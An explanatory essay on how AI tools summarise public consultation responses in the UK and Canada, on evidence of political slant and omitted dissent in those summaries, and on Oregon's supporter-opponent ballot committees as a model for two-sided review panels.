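# Review of AI-generated consultation summaries by panels of opposing partisans

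## How AI summaries of public consultations are made and what a two-sided panel would check

In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal or a set of questions and invites anyone with an interest to reply before it decides. Most consultations ask respondents to tick boxes and then explain their answers in their own words. Replies come from private citizens, companies, charities and professional bodies, and sometimes from campaigns that give their supporters a ready-made form. The equivalent in the United States is notice-and-comment rulemaking. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main way for citizens to influence federal regulation. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

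When a consultation draws 100,000 responses, ministers read a consultation summary, a short text that reports what members of the public and organisations said in response to the government's request for views. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of the water industry in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses in the spring of 2025. Its final summary runs to 81 pages, about one for every 600 responses. The responses and other evidence then informed recommendations to the UK and Welsh governments, according to the Commission's *Independent Commission for Water*. In the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, officials credit an AI tool with speeding up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

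A minister who reads only the summary cannot tell whether an argument is missing because nobody made it or because it was dropped when the summary was produced. This makes it hard for the minister, the summary's most important reader, to notice slant, which is a text's tendency to favour one side through wording, emphasis or omissions. One possible safeguard is a two-sided panel, a group of reviewers from opposing sides in which each side must accept the text. The slant such a panel could catch depends on how the summary is produced.

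### The Consult pipeline

The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult to sort consultation responses, a job that civil servants or contractors otherwise do by hand over several months. The tool sends a chain of instructions to a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. That model was OpenAI's GPT-4o when DSIT published its official description of the tool, *Consult*, in May 2025. The team is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

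Consult produces a list of themes for each question and a record of which responses mention each theme. Officials write the consultation summary themselves from that material.

The model first expands the consultation question with background on the consultation's aims, to give later steps context. Next it labels each free-text response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then groups the responses into batches by label and lists the themes in each batch. The grouping probably helps the smaller camp, whose arguments get their own batches. But it relies on the labels, and in a test by DSIT these matched a senior policy adviser's judgement about 85% of the time, which was about as well as human labellers did.

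The model then merges similar themes into one shorter list, which can hide specific arguments. DSIT gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, with themes such as "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". If some respondents feared for corner shops and others for jobs in advertising, a merged theme of "economic effects" would be accurate but would mention neither concern. A later version of the software, described on the package index PyPI, has an optional step that cuts the list to a target number of themes, and a lower target forces more merging.

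After the themes are merged, the model rewrites any whose wording implies agreement or disagreement, so that the final list is neutral. This removes loaded labels, but it can also group opposing views under one heading. "Freedom of choice" could cover both a respondent who wants to buy what he likes and a parent who wants her children free from advertising. A count of responses under that heading does not show which view was more common unless officials also break it down by stance.

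The policy team that runs the consultation reviews the list and can add, edit or remove themes. Its members know the subject, but they may also have worked on the proposal under consultation. Once they sign off the themes, the model assigns each response to every theme that applies, or to none, and gives a reason. Officials see the totals on a dashboard, read the responses behind them and write the report. In Scotland, where the tool was first used live on some 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures, experts also checked every response by hand. DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) announced that later consultations would not repeat that full check.

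The largest test of the counts' accuracy used a 2025 consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI had 125 people review the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses. In the main phase, reviewers left the tool's choices unchanged for 73% of responses. Two reviewers of the same response gave identical answers only 65% of the time, and the team concludes that Consult's choices matched reviewers' choices more often than reviewers' choices matched each other.

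That comparison makes the tool look better than it should, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer and edited it. When two people separately edit the same draft, their versions usually differ more from each other than either does from the draft. The government's figures for the water review have a similar problem. Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but Consult had two chances to match. The tool still does well, though by a smaller margin, in a fairer comparison from the same review. This uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool adds a wrong theme or misses a right one. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

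The details of the benefits test are more useful for judging slant than its headline result. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200 in the main phase, as making a substantive point that no listed theme covered. They added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so by their standard Consult applied too few labels. Themes moved only half a place in the ranking on average, but the team excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses from that calculation. An argument that few people make, but that one side considers decisive, could therefore be missed without affecting the result.

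### The transport department's tool

The Department for Transport developed a separate system, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute. CAT runs on Google's Gemini models. Horton (2026) reports its rollout in the department in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*. The fullest account is the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

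CAT makes several independent passes over the same responses, shuffling their order each time, and then merges the resulting themes. Shuffling makes sense because *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of debates in the European Parliament, found that models systematically under-represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. It also found that language and political affiliation affected who was excluded. CAT also keeps a separate list of rare themes for points that only a handful of respondents make but that could matter for policy.

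Officials then read a random sample of responses and drop, reword, merge, split or add themes. The tool assigns themes to responses only after this review. It uses a majority vote, so a theme counts as present only if most of the models find it in the response. Voting removes mistakes that one model makes alone but not those that the models share, and CAT's models all belong to one family.

In the department's worked example, with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, officials would begin by reading 120 responses, enough to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme that appears in at least 5% of responses. A theme in 1% of responses has about a 30% chance of being missing from the sample. The separate list of rare themes may still include it, if the model detected it and officials keep it. Officials may also remove themes they consider unimportant for policy, and a campaigner might well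 say that this step introduces the slant.

The department tested CAT both blind and on live consultations. In the blind test, people drew up themes without seeing the tool's list, and CAT found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%. On live consultations, where officials began with the tool's list and corrected it, the figure was 90%. The F1 score for assigning themes was 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in the live one. The datasets differed and the models improved between the tests, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause for the higher live scores. But the department itself warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and members of a two-sided panel who receive a finished summary would be prone to it too.

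The Department for Transport found no evidence that CAT was systematically less accurate for any group it could examine by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. The test covered three questions and 3,612 answers from people recruited online, but included too few people over 70 or without qualifications to analyse those groups. It examined only how themes were assigned, not the earlier step of generating them. The Incubator for AI likewise found no difference in accuracy between disabled and other respondents in the benefits consultation. Neither evaluation compared accuracy for supporters and opponents of the proposal, the comparison that would matter most to a two-sided panel.

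Officials can also introduce slant at two points that neither tool covers. They choose the quotations, so a summary with correct counts can still quote one side's most thoughtful respondent and the other's angriest. They also decide which submissions to analyse. In a 2023 UK consultation on tobacco and vaping, officials excluded 90,835 of 118,756 submissions as machine-generated, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. All but two of the excluded submissions opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the rest were in favour. Counting every submission would have put support below 20%. The exclusion looks right, since the entries arrived at high frequency from a small cluster of internet addresses and repeated each other's wording. But it also determined the apparent result, so both sides would have reason to inspect the filter.

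### Two tests of slant in model-written summaries

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, a short paper from the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), measured partisan lean directly. They collected 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 on five disputed subjects in US politics. Four language models summarised each article three times: once from a Democratic viewpoint, once from a Republican one, and once neutrally. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the neutral summaries from the partisan ones. Their index is

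P = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral),

where diff stands for how well the classifier separates the two sets. If it could tell neutral from Democratic summaries 80% of the time and neutral from Republican ones 90% of the time, P would be −10 percentage points. A negative value therefore means that the supposedly neutral summaries resemble the Democratic ones more.

| Subject | Mean P (%) | Largest P (%) |
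|---|---|---|
| Gun control and gun rights | −3.63 | −9.49 |
| Healthcare | −3.09 | −6.14 |
| Abortion | −2.79 | −4.30 |
| Immigration | −2.57 | −5.66 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.05 | −2.98 |

The lean is modest and in the same direction on every subject. The index compares each neutral summary with the model's own idea of how a Democrat or a Republican writes, so a model that caricatures Republican prose would get a negative score even if its neutral summaries were fair. The four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2) date from 2023 and are well behind anything a government would choose now.

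Later studies of news summaries disagree about which way the summaries lean. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles, so an even-handed summary would draw about a third of its content from each. Llama-3 models leaned moderately right, small Qwen2.5 models leaned left, and the largest Qwen2.5 models leaned centre-right. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which used 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, the lean varied with how closely the summary resembled partisan coverage in general. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries had significantly less political slant than the original articles, although it used another language model to rate them. On this evidence, a government cannot assume a fixed lean and correct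 for it, and would have to check each summary individually.

The second test, *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, used 10,000 public comments to US federal agencies. Models with security clearance for federal use summarised each comment first without any information about its author, then with a stated age, gender, education, political affiliation and location, which the researchers varied. The comment stayed the same, so any consistent change in the summary must come from the stated details about the author.

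In initial testing, gendered phrases such as "She urges" appeared only for women, and the framing of a comment shifted with the author's stated politics. The researchers combined their measures into an index on which 1.0 means that demographic information makes no difference, and the models averaged below 0.5. They interpreted this as citizens receiving less than half of equal representation, which goes too far without a baseline, because models word the same summary differently from one run to the next and some of the drop could be ordinary variation. For partisan review, the shift in framing by party is the more worrying result. CAT's instructions leave out demographic information, which removes the most direct cause of such shifts, but a submission that mentions a party or a trade union would still hint at its author's politics.

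Consultations mix thousands of views, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that models risk under-representing the minority ones. A news test cannot measure this further problem.

### The parts of a two-sided panel

A side is a group of people who hold one of the opposing positions, defined either by party or by their view on the issue. Party is easier to establish and suits a subject such as gun law. It would be of little use for the rules on booking driving tests, one of the consultations on which the transport department used CAT, because the dispute there might be between learners and driving schools. Defining sides by the issue works better in such cases, and respondents have already stated their view. But a stated view is easy to fake, and some disputes have more than two sides. For example, water companies, bill-payers and anglers may all want different things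 from a regulator.

The next choice is what the reviewers see. If they see only the summary, they can judge its tone, wording and balance of quotations, but they can't check its counts, and they can spot a missing argument only if they already know that somebody made it. Access to all the submissions would let them check both, but nobody will read 50,000. A workable compromise is to give them a random sample of submissions, the full list of themes, a record of what officials merged or removed, and the rule for excluding responses. Given the anchoring problem, it would make sense for them to read the sample before the summary. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck makes the related argument that one should be able to trace a synthesis back to its evidence, and that the people it represents should be able to contest it.

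The acceptance rule is the number of reviewers on each side who must approve a summary before it counts as accepted. On a panel with ten reviewers per side, a simple majority of all twenty would let one side pass a summary with the support of a single opponent. Requiring seven approvals from each side prevents this, but it also lets any four reviewers on one side block the summary. A veto is the power of one reviewer or one side to block a summary that the others accept, and a unanimity rule gives every reviewer a veto. Approval means that a reviewer judges the summary acceptable or fair, which does not establish that it is faithful to the submissions.

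The last part is the fallback for when the sides do not agree. A court or a neutral office might decide, or the government might publish its own draft with the objections attached. The fallback affects how the sides behave before it is used. If the government's draft stands whenever the panel fails to agree, the side that likes the draft has no reason to accept changes. If no summary is published, a side that expects the summary to make it look unpopular gains by refusing to agree.

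The checks in Consult and CAT rely on officials, who are meant to be impartial and who bring training and knowledge of the policy. Scottish officials who worked with Consult even praised it for limiting how far analysts could project their own preconceptions. But officials work for the government whose proposal is under discussion, and they may share a view of what counts as relevant. Members of a two-sided panel need not be impartial. Each side looks for the errors that hurt it, and the design depends on the two searches together covering most of what matters. Expertise alone does not settle who should do the checking. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations texts through four ways of using AI and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. Somebody has to make a judgement, and a two-sided panel gives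 that role to opposing partisans instead of officials.

No government or other public body is known to have put an AI-assisted consultation summary before a two-sided panel. *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, from the British research foundation Nesta, describes 18 sessions in which 144 members of the public discussed Consult, an AI tool for this analysis. Of these participants, 60% felt positive about its use, 85% called human oversight a necessary safeguard, and one wanted assurance that the model did not lean left or right. But they assessed the tool in general rather than accepting or rejecting a particular summary, and they did not sit as opposing sides. Dembrane, a European product described in Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), comes closer by letting participants challenge and refine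 an analysis of their own discussions. It records small groups and produces the analysis while they are still in the room. However, the participants review it as one group, and people who disagree with each other are not required to both accept the result.

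## Canada's 2025 consultation on AI strategy and what its summary left out

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public what a new national AI strategy should contain. The ministry in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked 26 questions under eight headings, such as research, infrastructure and public trust. In 30 days it received about 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 people and organisations. A task force of 28 experts also submitted 32 papers. ISED published its report on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). ISED also released the raw responses and the expert papers, so outsiders could compare them with the report. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the report's critics depended on these releases.

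Some people objected to the consultation before the summary was published. Only three of the 26 questions concerned safety and public trust, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026). More than 160 academics, lawyers and organisations signed an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), and some of them later opened a rival "people's consultation". Scassa reports that the group said it would boycott the official one. Some of the most committed critics may therefore be missing from the 64,600 responses, and comparing a summary with its submissions cannot reveal their absence.

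### How ISED produced the report

According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the survey program SimpleSurvey identified keywords, topics and sentiment in the responses. ISED also built its own process, which used four language models to clean the responses and sort them into themes and subthemes: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and required at least 90% success in assigning responses to categories. Outside researchers advised on the method, including how to find important minority opinions.

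ISED also used the models' output in the report's prose, paraphrasing it or copying it directly without marking the source of each passage. Officials who use the British tool Consult write the summary themselves. The 90% standard applies to the sorting and provides little evidence about the prose, because a correctly sorted response can still be left out when someone summarizes its category in a sentence. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, also reports in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that ISED did not disclose its prompts or how it measured success.

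ISED reduced each of the eight headings to a few paragraphs, then summarised them all in a one-page conclusion. The section on public trust reports that many respondents were strongly sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict regulation, with penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusion instead reports a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification, audits and AI literacy programmes. A minister who read only that page would not learn that many respondents distrusted the technology itself. Scassa calls this a convenient consensus around where the government was probably heading anyway. She slightly overstates how much the conclusion plays down regulation, since it still mentions strict liability laws under security.

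### Missing disagreements and missing numbers

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist compared the 32 expert papers with ISED's account of them. He uploaded the papers to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and disagreements. Their summaries were blunter than ISED's. The experts argued that Canada was good at research and bad at turning it into products, and some blamed slow government decisions. Some also thought that grants had shielded companies from competition and that the government should buy their products instead. ISED's text mentions procurement and commercialisation, but as goals to pursue alongside all the others.

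Regulation is the clearest case. Geist found that some experts wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. ISED's section on the expert papers reports "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation but omits the warning.

Geist's method has a weakness because he asked a chatbot for disagreements, and a chatbot will list some when asked. A request for themes alone could have produced a smoother text from the same papers, without anyone at ISED deciding to soften them. However, the disagreement was real. A human reporter read all 348 pages for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* and found much the same thing. The experts agreed about what was wrong, but their remedies varied widely and sometimes conflicted. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*,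 the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost extends the complaint to the whole report, which calls for robust regulation in some places and lighter regulation in others without indicating how often people asked for each.

In one sentence near the end of its account of the public responses, ISED describes stakeholders as "divided between optimism for AI’s potential and skepticism about its risks", but it does not give the size of either group. BetaKit's main complaint was that the report does not show how many respondents held each view. For example, ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract talent but did not specify who they were or how many. The two British tools give officials a count for every theme. ISED also sorted its responses into categories, so it could presumably have published similar counts.

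BetaKit later searched the submissions for keywords and reported the results in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. The minister's office pointed to the published data but did not comment on how ISED had weighted the responses. The counts suggest that harms were a major subject of the consultation, and ISED's report gave readers no figures from which to judge this. The counts do not show that supporters and critics were equally numerous, because keywords are a crude measure of opinion. For example, BetaKit counted "ethical" as a sign of concern about harm, although a respondent might use the word to praise Canadian research, and one of ISED's questions asked how to keep research "ethically grounded".

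### Mahajan's audit of two summaries

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026), Sachit Mahajan, a researcher at ETH Zurich, measured how closely ISED's text reflected individual submissions. He examined two six-sentence sections, one on education and skills and the other on safe AI and public trust. He has since revised the paper and changed its most striking claim.

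According to the current abstract, posted by The Living Library, a site that collects governance research, the study covered 5,253 records from 2,861 participants. On average, the official summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on which model converted the texts into numbers. Low coverage was concentrated in certain groups, especially critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight. Mahajan also assembled summaries from extracts of the submissions. At the same length as the official summaries, these covered the submissions better, both on average and for the worst-covered submissions.

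Coverage here means how closely a submission is reflected by at least one sentence of the summary. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers, then converted it into a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Each summary sentence also became a vector. The coverage of submission i is

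c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ),

where eᵢ is the vector of the submission, sⱼ is the vector of summary sentence j, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Only the best match counts. A submission that scores 0.58 against one sentence and below 0.40 against the other five has a coverage of 0.58.

A submission had low coverage if

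c(i) < c̄ − σ,

where c̄ is the mean coverage of all submissions on that topic and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The mean was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust, which put the cut-offs at 0.39 and 0.42.

By this rule, 16.9% of education submissions and 15.3% of trust submissions had low coverage, and the first version described their authors as "effectively excluded". These totals are almost useless for judging the quality of the summaries. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean, so a far better summary could produce the same percentage. Comparing groups is more useful, because a summary that reflected all groups equally well would produce low scores at the same rate in each.

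Mahajan found the groups with an algorithm that sorts similar vectors together. It produced nine groups for education and seven for trust, and a language model read ten typical submissions from each group and named it. The table gives the first version's results for five of these groups.

| Topic | Group | Submissions | Share with low coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
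| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concluded that the summaries under-represented dissent, but the pattern in education is less clear. The three worst-covered groups there account for 397 of the 421 low scores, and one of them, on holistic education, is not obviously hostile to AI. At most 24 of the 304 submissions (8%) in a separate group, labelled as sceptical of AI in education, could have scored low, so scepticism alone did not lead to low coverage.

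What people were sceptical about seems to have mattered more. The group that criticised educational technology wrote about data exploitation, corporate control of school technology and the loss of traditional teaching. ISED's six sentences on education list job displacement, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency" as concerns, but none of the group's three. This omission is stronger evidence than the scores alone because anyone can confirm it by comparing the two texts.

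### Why the comparison with random text changed

In the first version, Mahajan reported that both official summaries had lower coverage than random ones. He drew six submissions at random, treated them as a summary, calculated everyone's coverage and repeated this 2,000 times. The random summaries averaged 0.565 on education, where the official one scored 0.514, and 0.579 on trust, where the official one scored 0.533. He described these gaps as shortfalls of 9.1% and 8.0%.

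That comparison gave the random summaries an advantage. Each randomly drawn item was one person's combined answers to as many as three questions, while each official item was a single sentence, and a longer text can cover more subjects. Submissions also resemble one another in form because they answer the same questions and often use the first person, and embedding models can detect these similarities as well as shared content. When Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length, the official summaries did better on average, so length is the most likely reason for the reversal. The revision also corrects the number of respondents. The first version gave it as 5,253, which counted 2,392 people twice because they had answered on both topics.

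The claim that ISED would have done better to pick submissions at random should no longer be repeated. The findings that some groups were poorly covered and that extracts from the submissions could achieve better coverage appear in both versions. In the revised version, Mahajan tested extracts of the same length as the summary and scored them on submissions he had not used to choose them, which guards against tailoring the extracts to the test. The result answers the objection that six sentences left no room to do better. However, extracts chosen for their coverage have an obvious advantage when coverage is what is measured, and a string of extracts may make a poor briefing for a minister.

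### What similarity can show about fair treatment

Low coverage can result from ordinary summarising. Mahajan gives the example of a respondent who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, which a summary reports as concern about job displacement. The two phrases are only moderately similar, but the summary is arguably adequate. He therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. The shortest fifth of submissions also scored about 0.04 lower than the rest after adjustment for other features of the text, so a blunt comment such as "keep AI out of schools" may score badly partly because it is brief.

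High coverage can also hide unfair treatment, because similarity reflects subject matter more reliably than opinion. "Schools should teach with AI" and "schools should not teach with AI" have the same subject and most of the same words, so their vectors will usually be similar. The education summary says respondents emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training". According to the first version of the audit, the closest submissions wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI-focused training altogether. Raising the subject would improve the summary's coverage score, even though the summary weakened the demand.

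The measure also doesn't account for how many respondents held each view. The sentence "some respondents opposed AI" would give opponents good coverage whether they made up 4% of respondents or 40%, so a summary could pass Mahajan's test and still deserve BetaKit's complaint. The audit also compared each submission only with six sentences on its own topic, so it doesn't count a critic's point as covered if the point appears elsewhere in the report, for instance in the sentence about optimism and scepticism.

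Two of the first version's stronger claims go beyond its data. One is that the gaps are a structural property of summarising by language model. Mahajan had no entirely human-written summary of the same submissions for comparison, and ISED's staff edited the models' output, so the omissions could have come from the models or the staff. The other is that the pattern was inconsistent with "good-faith compression", partly because only 13.2% of the 2,272 key phrases in the education submissions also appeared in the summary. But any six-sentence summary of 2,496 submissions will leave out most of their phrases, even if it is written in good faith.

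ISED asked which skills a modern digital economy requires, and some people replied by rejecting AI. An official could reasonably regard that as a failure to answer the question, while an opponent of AI could see it as the most important answer. Whether such replies belong in the summary cannot be settled by a similarity score. It is a judgement about relevance, which a two-sided panel would have to make.

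### What a two-sided panel would have needed

Reviewers would have needed to read some of the submissions to notice that criticism of educational technology was missing. If they had read 120 of the education responses at random, as in the British transport department's worked example, about eight would have come from the group that criticised educational technology, and about 40 from the three groups labelled as critical, opposed or sceptical. The official summary of these responses opens by saying that respondents "had a clear view" of what Canada needed. Reading those 40 submissions would have given a critic of AI good reason to reject that sentence, with no need for vector calculations.

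Officials could have used Mahajan's scores to choose a second set of submissions for the panel to read, those the summary covered least. They could then have asked the panel whether the summary had fairly condensed each one or dropped it. The panel would also have needed a count for each theme, broken down by respondents' attitude to AI, to judge words such as "many" and "strongly".

Supporters of AI also had reason to object, since the report left out the experts' warnings about excessive regulation. Both sides could have gained from a text that described the disagreements openly, so they might have agreed on a revision easily. Finding critics willing to serve on a panel might have been harder. The people behind the open letter had rejected the whole process, and a panel reviewing the summary could not change the things they complained about, which were the deadline, the questions and the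 membership of the task force.

The choice of critics for a panel would have mattered too. People who wanted AI regulated might well have approved the trust summary, since it already included certification, independent audits and penalties. People who wanted less AI, or none in schools, had more to object to, so a panel would have needed to include them in particular. ISED could have recruited them from its respondents.

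A panel with seats allotted by political party might have missed these people altogether. In a Leger poll from August 2025, cited by CityNews, 85% of respondents wanted governments to regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, too large a majority to come from one party. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reports that the opposition Conservatives called the Liberal government's strategy "very short on details" when it was released in June 2026. A Liberal and a Conservative reviewer could both have wanted a more detailed plan for adopting AI and still have accepted an education summary that omitted the case against using AI in schools.

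## Oregon's committees of supporters and opponents who explain ballot measures

Oregon voters decide some state laws directly. Citizens who collect enough signatures can propose a law or force a vote on one the legislature has passed, and legislators can also refer measures to the ballot. Before the election, the state mails every address a voters' pamphlet with a short official explanation of each measure. A committee of the measure's supporters and opponents writes this explanation together, whatever their party. Choosing members by their position on the issue would also have suited the Canadian consultation, where a panel split by party might have missed the strongest critics of AI.

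Oregon's committees are the closest existing institution to a two-sided panel, because supporters and opponents have to produce one impartial text for the public. But only three of a committee's five members need to approve the text, so one side and the neutral member can outvote the other side.

### How a committee writes its statement

The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 251* (2025), the part of state law that governs the pamphlet, sets out the procedure. The petition's sponsors, called chief petitioners, appoint two members by the 120th day before the election. The Secretary of State, the elected official who runs Oregon's elections, appoints two opponents by the 118th day. These four then choose a fifth member. If they have not done so by the 111th day, the Secretary chooses one.

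The committee has until the 99th day before the election to file an "impartial, simple and understandable" statement of no more than 500 words. The Secretary then holds a public hearing where anyone can suggest changes, and the committee may file a revised text by the 90th day. Anyone still dissatisfied has five more days to petition the state Supreme Court for a different statement, but only if someone suggested changes at the hearing. The court then certifies the final wording.

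The Legislative Counsel Committee, a group of legislators that oversees the legislature's lawyers, writes its own 500-word statement by the same deadline as a backup. The state prints it if the five members file nothing. If neither committee files a statement, voters get the measure without an explanation.

Members do not need legal training. People who want to serve as an opponent or a neutral member can volunteer through the Oregon Secretary of State's *Explanatory Statement Committee Appointment Interest Form*. The work can be quick. In July 2026, a committee prepared to explain an initiative that would have banned hunting, fishing and livestock farming. The Secretary of State's *Explanatory Statement Committees* lists half an hour for electing the fifth member and two hours for drafting. The Secretary then cancelled the hearing because the petition had only 104,262 of the 117,173 valid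 signatures it needed, according to Shumway (2026), in *Oregon initiative that would have banned most killing of animals*.

### Three votes out of five

At least three members must approve the original statement and any revision. The statement records any member's dissent but not the reasons for it. This rule has the same wording in the Oregon Legislature's *Section 251.215* (2019), which legislators last amended in 2011.

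With two supporters, two opponents and one neutral member, neither side can pass or block a text alone. Eight of the ten possible three-member majorities include somebody from each side. The other two consist of one side plus the neutral member, and these are the most likely majorities when people vote with their own side. They would not be enough under a mutual veto, such as the one in redistricting commissions that need votes from each party. Oregon could guarantee at least one approval from each side by requiring four votes, but then any two members could block the text.

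The neutral fifth member therefore has a great deal of power. In *Sizemore v. Myers* (1998), the Oregon Supreme Court reviewed testimony that the Secretary of State's staff had given to legislators in 1993. Nina Johnson guessed that "probably 99 percent of the time" the fifth member had to settle what counted as a measure's effect. This was a guess about one type of dispute, so it is not a rate of split votes. Her colleague Todd Jones described supporters and opponents each trying to win over the fifth member.

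That competition should encourage moderation, since a side that insists on loaded wording risks losing the deciding vote. It also makes deadlock unlikely, because the neutral member would have to reject both sides' drafts. But a filed statement does not show that both sides accepted it. And a side that expects the Secretary to appoint a sympathetic fifth member has a reason to turn down every candidate the other side suggests.

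### Agreement by leaving things out

Until 1993, the law required committees to explain "the measure and its effect". Jones told legislators that more than half of the nine committees in the 1992 general election had left out the effects. Their members reasoned that supporters and opponents would never agree on what a measure would do, since that was the whole dispute. When committees did describe effects, he said, the language they agreed on was "at best amorphous" and hard for ordinary readers to understand. Legislators responded by deleting the words "and its effect". The Oregon Supreme Court later ruled that committees may still describe effects but do not have to.

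Voters could find the missing arguments elsewhere in the pamphlet, where anyone can publish up to 325 words for or against a measure by paying $1,200 or collecting 500 signatures. A consultation summary is supposed to report the arguments itself, and it usually has no separate pages for them. If a two-sided panel reached agreement by cutting every disputed sentence, the minister would get a summary as bland as the Canadian report's one-page conclusion.

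Another reason for members to prefer vague wording is that opponents can quote a clear sentence back at them. In 2000, Bill Sizemore campaigned for a measure to restrict payroll deductions for political purposes and signed its explanatory statement, which acknowledged that unions could not require political contributions under existing law. Union members quoted that acknowledgment in the Oregon Secretary of State's *State Voters Pamphlet* (2000) and argued that Sizemore himself knew the measure was unnecessary. A campaigner who approved a consultation summary reporting that most respondents disagreed with her would take the same risk.

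The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 374* (2021) would have replaced the joint committee with separate committees of proponents and opponents, ending the search for shared wording. The law still provides for the joint committee.

### What the court means by "impartial"

The 1990 case *Sollis v. Hand* concerned a law on taxing public pensions. Among other things, the law gave retired government workers a tax exemption of up to $5,000 and extra payments to members of the state pension system. In its statement, the committee listed these benefits, then said that private retirees would not get the exemption and that several groups, including federal retirees and Portland police, would not get the payments. Jack Sollis asked the court to remove the sentences about these exclusions.

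The court agreed. In *Sollis v. Hand*, Justice Graber (1990) explained that choosing a few "non-effects" was not impartial, because it could prompt the groups named to vote no. The sentences could also mislead someone who had retired from a government job and later from a private one into thinking he would not get the exemption. The court accepted one more of Sollis's six objections and replaced "tax refund" with "additional benefit payment", which matched the ballot title and described the payments more accurately.

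The same reasoning applies to a consultation summary. "Respondents did not mention the cost to small shops" could be true, but so could hundreds of similar sentences, and an author who picks that one suggests that the cost is not a concern. To detect the problem, readers would have to ask why the sentence was there, not just whether it was accurate. The committee that filed the 1990 statement had members from both sides, as the law required, but that did not prevent the problem.

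*Sizemore v. Myers* concerned a 1998 measure that would have banned the use of public resources to collect political funds. The committee's statement gave three examples, in bold type, of things that "would be illegal" if the measure passed. Two of them were deducting money from public employees' wages for a group that spends it on politics and printing paid political statements in the voters' pamphlet. Sizemore, the outvoted committee member, supported the measure. He dissented from the statement, suggested changes at the hearing and then brought the case.

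The judges sided with Sizemore on presentation. They removed the bold type because it drew attention to the predicted effects and away from the description of the measure. They also deleted "illegal", which the committee members defending the statement had by then agreed to give up. But they kept all three examples, including the pamphlet example, which Sizemore considered wrong. The court changes a statement only if its inadequacy is "beyond reasonable argument", and it does not decide which side has predicted a measure's effects correctly. An appeal can therefore remove loaded wording, but it leaves most disputes over content to whichever three members voted together. It protects the losing side much less than a veto would.

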